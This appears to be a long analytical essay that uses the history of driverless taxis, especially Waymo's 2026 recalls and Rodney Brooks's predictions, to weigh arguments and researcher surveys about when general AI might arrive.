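Waymo stopped using freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs. Waymo resumed freeway driving at the end of July, but California barred the company from freeways in November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it stopped freeway driving nationwide on 17 November. Until then it had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

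Two more recalls followed within days. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned people directing traffic by hand. Both applied to all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The first shows that the earlier recall had not fixed the problem of closed roads. In 2014 Autor had given police officers directing traffic as an example of what Google's car left to its operator, and the second recall shows that Waymo's cars could still fail to stay stopped for an officer's signal in 2026.

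Despite this, Waymo kept growing in cities. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities after service opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. On 2 December Waymo extended accounts for teenagers to six more cities. CFi.CN's *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on that announcement, gives the latest totals as more than 500,000 paid rides a week and 15 cities.

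It is less clear whether this makes a good business. In California, the cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles without a passenger between July and September, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including a fleet that grew faster than demand. The number of stops with remote assistance rose in line with miles driven, so empty trips use staff time as well as electricity.

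Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel and carried passengers free in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco in 2025. By July 2026 it had enlarged its San Francisco area, but Brooks thought the service was still not really open to the public. Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Musk said in October that the fleet would reach 500 by the end of the year, but in November he said it would double, to about 60. Brooks wrote in July 2026 that Tesla's taxis still had an employee in the car or in another car close behind.

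### Brooks's scoring of July 2026

Waymo's success challenged Brooks's prediction that no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would exist before 2032. Brooks (2020) had said in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that he would mark a prediction red if it was "provably wrong" because he had been too pessimistic. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had described, about eight years early. But he did not count it, because people were helping the cars, and he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he predicted but fall short of what companies had promised.

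In his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks says that in 2018 everyone understood a self-driving taxi to be a car that drove itself, whereas Waymo relies on three groups of people. Customer agents take passengers' calls, remote staff give the cars instructions, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. An ordinary taxi driver does all of this. The main economic attraction of driverless taxis was removing that labour, so Brooks has good reason to care how much of it remains. He expects that how often people have to intervene will determine whether the companies make a profit.

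Brooks's reading of the 2018 wording is harder to defend. The prediction was for a "driverless" service and did not mention remote help, although the idea was already familiar. Boss's team had suggested it after the 2007 contest, and in 2017 California's draft rules for testing cars with no driver inside required a communication link to a remote operator. Brooks himself defines the original idea as a car without "a remote driver offering control inputs", and Waymo's staff normally give advice while the software steers and brakes. IIHS places Waymo's cars at Level 4 on the industry's scale, meaning that they do all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions.

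Human Progress argues that 70 assistants could not cover 3,000 cars unless the cars handled the vast majority of situations themselves. With about 43 cars each, the assistants cannot watch every car continuously. Some of the help people give, such as shutting a car door, is also not driving.

Brooks's better objection concerns the word "arbitrary" in his prediction. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the app chose where to collect him and rarely dropped him at his own house. When he made the prediction in 2018, he noted that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do what it described, and most of their drivers would have stopped at his door. But his first taxi prediction was about a service with "dedicated" stops, marked like bus stops. In contrast to "dedicated", "arbitrary" most naturally means that passengers can choose where to start and end their trips within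 the area. Waymo allows this, though passengers may have to walk a short distance. On this reading, Brooks's date was wrong by about eight years.

He applies a looser standard to the prediction about 50 cities, where he agrees to count services with remote assistance. He says this prediction is still safe because Waymo cannot expand that fast. Counting such services would, however, make the 2032 prediction wrong. The first restricted service also arrived a few months earlier than he forecast, if the suburbs of Phoenix count as a major city.

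"No earlier than" predictions also favour a pessimist, since they fail only if something happens too soon. Brooks's date of 2028 for the 50 cities would score just as well if the true date turned out to be 2060. Still, he named specific years when better-funded people were naming much earlier ones, and he was far closer than Musk or the carmakers on how quickly services would spread. In July 2026 he expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of the year, and it had 14 by September. Waymo would have to add at least 35 more before January 2028 to prove him wrong about the 50.

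## What driving shows about general intelligence

Driving is a poor measure of progress towards strong AI. A driver has to avoid serious mistakes for millions of miles, whereas a machine can do some very difficult intellectual work if only one of its attempts is right, provided that someone can tell which one. Even so, slow progress in driverless cars convinced some people that general intelligence must be far off, while others saw each success on the road as a sign that it was getting closer.

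### Brooks's lower bound

In May 2019 Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, took up Urmson's new estimate that driverless cars would spread over 30 to 50 years. Urmson ran a driverless car company, so he had every reason to be hopeful, and Brooks thought his caution deserved respect. Brooks drew a conclusion from it about general intelligence:

1. A machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car at least as well as a person.
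2. No machine will be able to drive that well for at least 30 years.
3. No machine will therefore have human-level general intelligence for at least 30 years.

The reasoning is valid. If every AGI can drive, the first AGI cannot arrive before the first machine that can drive. Brooks thought driving requires much less than general intelligence, and he corrected readers who thought he had claimed otherwise. He therefore considered driving "a very low bound" and expected AGI to arrive later still. His date for AGI at the time was 2300, which he said he had chosen to illustrate "the absolute inanity" of predicting such things.

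One reader doubted the first premise, because driving seemed closer to a reflex than to reasoning. Brooks replied that a machine unable to do what people can learn to do "is not as general as a human". That is true by definition if AGI has to match the whole range of human ability. Nilsson's employment test, for example, would include taxi driving among the jobs. But some definitions of AGI cover only mental work of the kind a person can do at a desk, and a machine could meet one of those without being able to drive. Madeleine, the blind patient whom Dreyfus's opponents cited, could not have learned to drive, and nobody took that as a limit on her intelligence.

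However, it is odd to exclude driving as a physical task, since turning a steering wheel takes little strength and Tesla staff sometimes drive its cars remotely. Driving differs from most desk work mainly because the driver must see and react correctly within about a second and often cannot undo a mistake. Anyone who uses Brooks's argument therefore has to say which kind of AGI is delayed, because the argument applies to a machine that can do everything people do but not to one that only does mathematics, programming and law.

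The second premise depends on what Urmson meant. Another reader collected his interviews, in which he expected small services within five years and a gradual spread over the following decades. Brooks answered that the early services would cover limited areas, and that the longer estimate was for Level 5, a car that can drive on any road at any time without human help. The reader's interpretation fits Urmson's words better. How fast driverless cars spread depends not only on the software but also on the cost of replacing vehicles, regulation and what passengers want. Motor cars took decades to replace horses after the first ones worked. Waymo opened its service in the suburbs of Phoenix to the public the year after Brooks wrote. No machine can yet drive on every road in all weather, so on the strictest reading the premise may still turn out to be true.

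Even then, Urmson's forecast could not support Brooks's conclusion by itself. A complete estimate of when machines will drive has to include the chance that somebody builds AGI by another route and then puts it in a car. Urmson was presumably thinking of engineers gradually improving software made for driving. If work on language produced AGI in 2035, it would prove his forecast wrong. Brooks can therefore be no more certain of his second premise than he is that AGI will not arrive first, which is what he was trying to establish.

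### Mitchell and the first-step fallacy

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives reasons to distrust the opposite inference, that a car that copes with a city street is a step towards general intelligence. It can seem like one because a driverless car has to recognise what is around it, predict what other people will do and choose an action, which together sound like a good part of general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opens the paper with the missed forecasts of driverless cars by 2020 and traces overconfidence about AI to four fallacies. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

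One fallacy is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance on a single task brings general intelligence closer. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

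Mitchell's examples are Deep Blue, Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which somebody had described as a step towards something much larger. Deep Blue's chess search and Watson's quiz-show software did not lead to anything general, but the method behind GPT-3, with more computing and further kinds of training, produced models that converse on almost any subject and write programs. A success may therefore turn out to be a first step or may lead no further.

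Judging a driverless car's general intelligence requires knowing whether what its software has learned helps with anything besides driving. So far there is little sign that it does. The Waymo that kept trying to squeeze past a nine-foot pallet on Brooks's street drew on the experience of a very large fleet, but still lacked what most adults know about deliveries.

Mitchell also criticises the belief that what is easy for people must be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained this contrast, known as *Moravec's paradox*, by evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to become good at seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing how complicated they are. Deliberate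 reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is more recent.

The paradox counts against Brooks's argument as well as the optimists'. Brooks called driving a very low bound because it uses so little of a person's intelligence. But if the order of difficulty is different for machines, they may be able to do a mathematician's work before they can do all of a taxi driver's work.

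Evolution is probably not the whole explanation. Mitchell lists holding a conversation and making sense of a scene among the things that are easy for people and hard for machines. Current models do both well, although vision is far older than language. One thing the two abilities have in common is the enormous number of examples of each on the internet.

Her other two fallacies matter less for driving. One is the *wishful mnemonic*, Drew McDermott's 1976 term for a name that implies a program has an ability it may not have. McDermott advised a programmer who had called a routine UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believed that it understood something. "Full Self-Driving", Tesla's name for a system that needed an attentive driver, is an equally good example.

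The last fallacy is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research suggesting that people's abstract concepts develop from having a body, and doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from emotions and a social life. But that research is about how humans think, and a machine might reach the same abilities in another way.

### Marcus's warning of another winter

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, saw a different link between cars and the rest of AI, through money and reputation. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he warned that if driverless cars proved unsafe when used in large numbers, or failed to reach full autonomy after many promises, "the whole field of AI could be in for ...".

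Marcus had technical reasons to expect trouble. In 1997 he had trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned to copy those and some even numbers they had not seen, but when he gave them 15, they produced 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place. Marcus argued that the far larger networks of 2018 still worked well only close to their training examples. A driverless car has much the same problem when it meets something new on the road.

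Uber, Ford and General Motors all gave up their driverless projects, but no AI winter followed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after Ford's decision, and companies went on to spend more on AI than ever before.

Marcus had overestimated how much the field's reputation depended on cars. In the 1980s a few large sponsors had lost patience with most of AI at once. By 2018, as Marcus himself noted, AI had far more practical uses than in the 1970s. People who had lost faith in driverless cars could also try a language model and judge for themselves whether it was useful.

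### The estimate of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

Driving can also serve as a *base rate*, a record of similar cases used to forecast a new one. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses it this way. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, which defined transformative AGI as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

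| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for each human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
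| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The rule behind the table is correct. For any events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and the same pattern extends to ten.

Driving is relevant mainly to the first two rows. The argument is that driving is much easier than all of human work, yet engineers had spent decades on it and forecasters had repeatedly predicted it too early, so another 20 years might not be enough for everything else. Allyn-Feuer had some credibility on this point because he wrote in 2016 that cars able to drive themselves within a set area would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021. Carmakers did miss their dates, although Waymo's Phoenix service had opened by then.

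The record of driving has less influence on the total than the argument suggests. If both of those steps were certain, the answer would still be only

0.40% / (0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 1.7%.

Most critics objected to multiplying the probabilities. They suspected a *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which a forecaster divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability without fully imagining that the earlier ones have succeeded, and ends up with a tiny product. A reader of the version posted online for discussion, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, pointed out that cheap computing and mass production of chips would tend to occur together. The reply was that the estimates allowed for this, since the 46 per cent for chips and power was for a world already on its way to AGI and would otherwise have been much lower.

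Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, had a stronger objection, which was that several of the ten items are only delays. A war, for example, could set AGI back by some years without preventing it by 2043. Delays should be added up and compared with the time available. Suppose a project needs 12 years of work and has 20 years to finish. Four independent setbacks each have a 30 per cent chance of happening, and each would delay it by three years. The project still finishes on time if no more than two of them happen, which has a probability of about 92 per cent. Treating every setback as fatal would give 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent.

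The list also has five ways for progress to go wrong and none for it to go unexpectedly well. One critic proposed adding three lucky breaks at 5 per cent each, such as an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific discoveries. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent,

about 35 times the original estimate. The reply conceded that including such events was very reasonable and gave much higher numbers.

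Christiano thought that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were using the same evidence about driving more than once. They held that existing algorithms were not good enough and that existing computers were far too small, but either problem would explain why cars could not yet drive themselves. As he read their figures, even 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably not match a human brain in 2043. If driving takes a tenth of a brain's computation, a car would need at least 10¹⁶ operations a second, and he put the computers in existing cars at about 10¹⁴. Anyone who accepted those figures should expect the cars to fail however good the algorithms were, and so could learn nothing about algorithms from the failure.

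Christiano later acknowledged that the figure for driving was his own inference and probably not justified. Even so, Waymo's success shows that driving needs far less computing than an estimate based on the brain would suggest, unless Waymo's computers are about a hundred times more powerful than he supposed.

He also asked them to forecast progress in driving. He thought human-level driving within ten years was much more likely than not, and anyone who agreed could hardly treat the fact that it had not yet arrived as strong evidence against AGI within twenty. His own record of forecasting driving was mixed. In *Self-driving car bets*, he recalls that in April 2016 he gave a 60 per cent chance of driverless taxis in ten cities within seven years. He lost the bet, but Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, about three years after his deadline.

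### Why proofs came before driving everywhere

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that driving had taken much longer than most people in the industry forecast. The difficulty is in deciding which other tasks will be as slow. Driving demands extreme reliability. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, people drive about 92 million miles for each death. Suppose that a car's software makes a fatal mistake only once in a million miles. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles a year at that time, so if this software had driven all of them, it would have killed

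3,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 3,000,000 people a year,

compared with the roughly 33,000 who actually died on the roads.

Now take a program that looks for a mathematical proof and fails 99.9 per cent of the time. After 3,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

If each attempted proof is written in a form that a computer can check, the checker discards the failures and only computing time is lost. The proof program is therefore useful, while the driving software is not, even though the proof program goes wrong about a million times as often.

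Programs also learn more easily when their results are easy to check. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Sanders explained why no company could train a program to drive overnight, as DeepMind had done with Go. A computer can represent a Go board exactly and work out who has won. Simulated streets are imperfect, so companies have to send out fleets of real cars and have people label the data and judge what the cars did. Learning from real collisions would be even more expensive. This explains the delay well, but it weakens the case for using driving as a base rate, because mathematics and much of programming are closer to Go.

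Tesla's driving system has improved much more slowly than AI systems have on software and reasoning tasks, according to measurements by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) estimates that the horizon doubles every two to six months for software and reasoning tasks. Tesla's system managed 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Over two years, doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by 64, while Tesla's rate multiplies it by about 2.3. The data are noisy and do not cover Waymo.

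High reliability is hard to achieve in desk work too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks models can complete with 80 per cent success are about a fifth as long as those they can complete with 50 per cent success. A model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would therefore reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and a driver must be far more reliable than that.

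The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of mathematics over driving. A checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem was worth proving or that its formal statement means what people intended. A driverless car can sometimes avoid a mistake by stopping and requesting remote assistance, though the San Francisco power cut showed the limits of that option.

In 2026 AI systems proved famous open conjectures while driverless cars were still confined to limited operating areas. Forecasters who used driving as a signpost had little reason to expect this order. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, for example, included a test requiring Tesla's system to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles in all the conditions in which people normally drive. A machine could fail that test and still solve problems that mathematicians had failed to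 solve for decades. Brooks's lower bound holds for a machine that must do everything a person can, since no car can yet drive everywhere, but it does not limit how soon machines will do original research. An optimist also cannot infer from the proofs that cars will drive everywhere, because a car, unlike a system searching for a proof, cannot discard its failed attempts.

The estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders depends a lot on how much human work resembles driving. Sanders gave the example of teaching children to swim, which no program could safely learn through millions of trials. Their definition of transformative AGI covers nearly all valuable work, so slow cases like this one count. But a computer can run and score many of the experiments in AI research, and machines that took over that research could speed up work on robots and cars. Christiano, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they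 differed most over how fast AI would improve itself, and the record of driverless cars has very little bearing on that.

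## What surveys of researchers found, 1972 to 2026

AI researchers' public statements are a poor guide to what they believe about strong AI. After the AI winters, many academics stopped giving dates, and those who continued tended to be the most confident. Anonymous surveys partly correct for this, because researchers who would never publish a forecast may still answer a questionnaire. In surveys since 1972, most respondents have expected human-level machines to arrive eventually, and only a minority have ruled them out. The dates they give are much less reliable, because small changes in wording have moved them by decades and researchers have often underestimated how much AI would improve at mathematics and programming within a few years.

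### The poll of 1972

Donald Michie, who defended his field against Lighthill, ran the earliest known survey. Powell found in the archives that Michie gave a questionnaire to ten men meeting at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972, on the first day and again on the last. He later put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Respondents estimated how many years would pass before a computer showed adult human-level intelligence, using a coarse scale from five years to fifty, with a further option for anything longer.

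In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Michie printed the results as a graph and warned that they were only "samples of subjective opinion". According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, respondents split roughly evenly between estimates of 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs thought it negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial.

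In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, used the 1972 poll to test the belief that early AI researchers always thought success was about twenty years away. The 63 answers had a median of fifty years, which pointed to 2022. Most later surveys had medians of thirty to forty years, so the computer scientists of 1972 were, if anything, more cautious than their successors. The coarse scale may exaggerate this, since someone who thought 35 years likely might have rounded up to fifty. Still, the 63 answers far outnumber the eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the collection Grace compared them with, and those eleven were public statements, which tend to be more optimistic.

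Some of Lighthill's correspondents expected machines to surpass the human level by 2000, which suggests how the legend arose. If Michie's respondents were typical, those correspondents were much more optimistic than most of their colleagues. Michie was hopeful about simple working systems, but he knew how hard everyday surroundings were for robots. He wrote that the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon and back had an easier mission than a robot sent to the tobacconist, because the robot might find the stairs blocked or the front door locked.

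The poll disproves only the claim that all early researchers were overoptimistic. A little over a quarter of the respondents chose twenty years or less and were wrong by 1992. The median answer was also too early, since no computer had reached the adult human level by 2022. Michie asked his question seventeen years after the Dartmouth proposal, when researchers had already seen many programs disappoint, so the answers cannot show what most of them believed in the 1950s.

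### Samples and results since 2012

The best-known modern surveys began in 2012 and 2013. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in the AGI conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people, 170 replied, and their median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040.

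Grace and several co-authors surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 they received 352 replies, a response rate of 21 per cent. They repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, when they wrote to authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the three rounds. For their main question, they asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's.

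The expected date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, little more than a year later and after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, it was 2047. The wider sample in 2023 does not seem to explain the shift, because respondents from the original two conferences held much the same opinions as the rest.

More recent surveys have asked about AGI by name. In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London e-mailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and asked, among other things, whether AGI was inevitable. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 per cent of those who answered agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent chose neither.

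The researchers' association AAAI ran a survey as part of a study of the field's future by 24 experienced researchers, among them Brooks, Etzioni, Russell and both chairs of the 2009 panel. The survey received 475 responses (AAAI 2025). About 67 per cent of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to O’Donovan and colleagues, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so this may not be 76 per cent of all 475. For example, slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent answered the questions on robots.

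The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the newest of these surveys from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also questions *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do better on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

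| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Not reported | Years until a computer reaches the adult human level | Median 50 years, or 2022 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 from four groups | 31% | 50% chance of a machine that can do most professions | 2040 |
| Grace and co-authors, 2016 | 352 conference authors | 21% | 50% chance of machines better at every task; at every occupation | 2061; 2136 |
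| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 conference authors | 17% | The same | 2060; 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 conference and journal authors | 15% | The same | 2047; 2116 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 7.6% | Is AGI inevitable? | 51% agree, 24% disagree |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | 475, mostly academics | Not reported | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
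| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Standing panel of experts and superforecasters | Not reported | Year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if before 2100 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |

### Tasks and occupations, years and probabilities

The table's dates for tasks and occupations are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later in 2023 and more than 60 years later in the other two rounds.

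Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave a later date for all occupations than for all tasks. One possible reason is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Imagining a machine performing surgery brings to mind a specific difficulty, which the abstract phrase "every task" does not. If this is the main reason, the later date reflects more thought about the obstacles, but it may also give too much weight to the hardest job.

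Answers also depended on whether the question asked for years or probabilities. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. The others gave the probability that machines would succeed within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with consistent beliefs who sees a 50 per cent chance within 20 years should say "20 years" on one form and "50 per cent" on the other. But in 2023 the group that named years put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, while the group that named probabilities put it 34 years away. A likely reason is that asking for the year of 90 per cent certainty implies that the event is bound to happen, while asking about the next ten years makes it easy to enter a small number.

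Wording does not fully explain the change between 2022 and 2023. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, while even the more cautious wording in 2023 produced a forecast of 34. Comparing rounds that used the same questions is safer than relying on any one date.

The combined date also hides a great deal of disagreement. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises over time, and then averaged the curves. The date in the table is the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. If three researchers put the chance of success by 2047 at 95, 45 and 10 per cent, the average is

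(95 + 45 + 10) / 3 = 50 per cent,

although one of them is almost certain and another thinks it very unlikely.

The result from the Forecasting Research Institute needs a different correction. Panellists first estimated the probability that most of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The median expert said 80 per cent. They then *assumed* that this would happen and gave a date, for which the median was 2050. Combining the two medians gives a rough overall chance by 2050 of

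0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent.

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 per cent. Experts put the conditional chance at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057.

That is ten years later than the 2047 forecast by conference authors in 2023, even though the institute's definition excludes physical work and allows a machine to cost more than a person, and AI had improved greatly in the meantime. The difference more likely comes from the choice of experts and the requirement that most of the panel agree, which could happen years after the first suitable machine, than from growing scepticism. In the summer of 2025, the institute had asked its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among experts who answered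 again nine months later, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

### What the AAAI result measures

AAAI's figure of 76 per cent is the most quotable evidence of academic scepticism, but it measures only doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI. Scaling up means using much the same methods with more data, more computing power and larger models. The question contains no date, so a researcher who thinks AGI is impossible would answer "very unlikely", as would one who expects it in 2200 and one who expects current methods to stall but thinks somebody will find a better one by 2030.

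Other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents thought symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, were missing. AAAI asked what share of these techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning, and 61.8 per cent of those who answered said at least half. These researchers wanted to combine neural networks with the kind of program Dreyfus had attacked, which makes sense only if they thought human-level reasoning was achievable. According to the chapter on robots, there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied machines that perform at or above human level.

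In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 24 per cent denied that AGI is inevitable. This is a rough upper limit on the share who think AGI is impossible in principle, since anyone who thinks so should also deny that it is inevitable. The true share is probably smaller, because a person can think AGI possible and still expect governments to ban it or companies to run out of money. In Etzioni's 2016 poll, 25 per cent said that superintelligence would never arrive, which sets a similar upper limit on the share who thought that more demanding goal impossible.

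The two recent results also fit together. If the same people had given both sets of answers, the share who both thought AGI inevitable and doubted that scaling would produce it would have been at least

51 + 76 − 100 = 27 per cent.

The surveys had different samples, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that many researchers could consistently hold both views.

Press coverage narrowed the question further. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, although AAAI had asked about current AI approaches in general. AAAI's wording could also be read more broadly, because companies now improve language models with new kinds of training as well as greater size, and the question includes no rule for deciding when a modified approach stops being current. If such a model became an AGI, sceptics and optimists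 could both say they had been right.

### Who answers

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not reply. The 7.6 per cent response rate at University College London corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 whose answers the researchers analysed were only 4.3 per cent of those invited. This matters if opinion affects the decision to reply. Suppose that people who think AGI inevitable were twice as likely to take part as everyone else. A true share of 34 per cent would then appear as

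(2 × 34) / (2 × 34 + 66) ≈ 51 per cent,

which is the published result. There is no evidence that this happened, but a large sample offers no protection against it.

Grace and colleagues took more precautions. They paid participants, revealed little about the subject in the invitation, and compared response rates, which were mostly similar across groups. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts or alarmists filled the sample, but it also means most of the forecasts came from people who had given the question little thought.

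Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might have been biased towards alarmism. O'Donovan and colleagues noted that an organisation concerned with human extinction had run it, and argued that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. Their own survey asked what worried researchers most about AI, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. The criticism is fair for forecast dates, which depend heavily on how the question is worded. But the two surveys measure different things, since a person can see a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and worry more about fraud or unemployment. O'Donovan and colleagues also did not define AGI when they asked about inevitability, so respondents may have had very different machines in mind.

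Who is asked can matter as much as how the question is worded. Müller and Bostrom got replies from 65 per cent of the people at AGI conferences but only 10 per cent of the Greek association, so people who already worked on general intelligence made up 42 per cent of the total. The median date was 2040 for that group and 2050 for the most-cited authors. The research group Epoch AI describes a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, that used the same definition as Grace and colleagues. Half of them expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030; for the conference authors, the corresponding year was 2047. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most of that group expected AGI-like systems within a few years. They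 are not AI researchers, so their answers show how widely the expectation has spread but not whether it is sound.

There is little evidence that academics are more sceptical than researchers in industry, even though industry employers profit from confidence in AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the 3 per cent figure for existential risk was much the same in both groups. Researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worried too much about AI, but they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent against 4), perhaps because they see more of their companies' marketing. These figures do not measure when the two groups expect AGI, and samples in which academics outnumber industry researchers by about three to one are not well suited to comparing their forecasts.

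Forecasts differed more clearly by where respondents had studied. In all three rounds, those with a first degree from Asia gave significantly earlier dates than those with one from North America. In 2016 the median forecasts were 30 and 74 years away, respectively. Both groups published at the same conferences and presumably knew the same results, so a gap that large must come from something other than technical knowledge.

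### How accurate the forecasts have been

It is too early to judge most forecasts of AGI, but many forecasts about narrower abilities have now come due. In 2016 the conference authors expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and to drive a truck better than a person by 2027. ChatGPT was writing such essays before the end of 2022. The later surveys gave later dates than the first for truck driving, for the work of surgeons and shop assistants, and for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that appeared in both 2016 and the later surveys. Researchers had become somewhat less optimistic about practical work, although they now expected machines that could do everything to arrive sooner.

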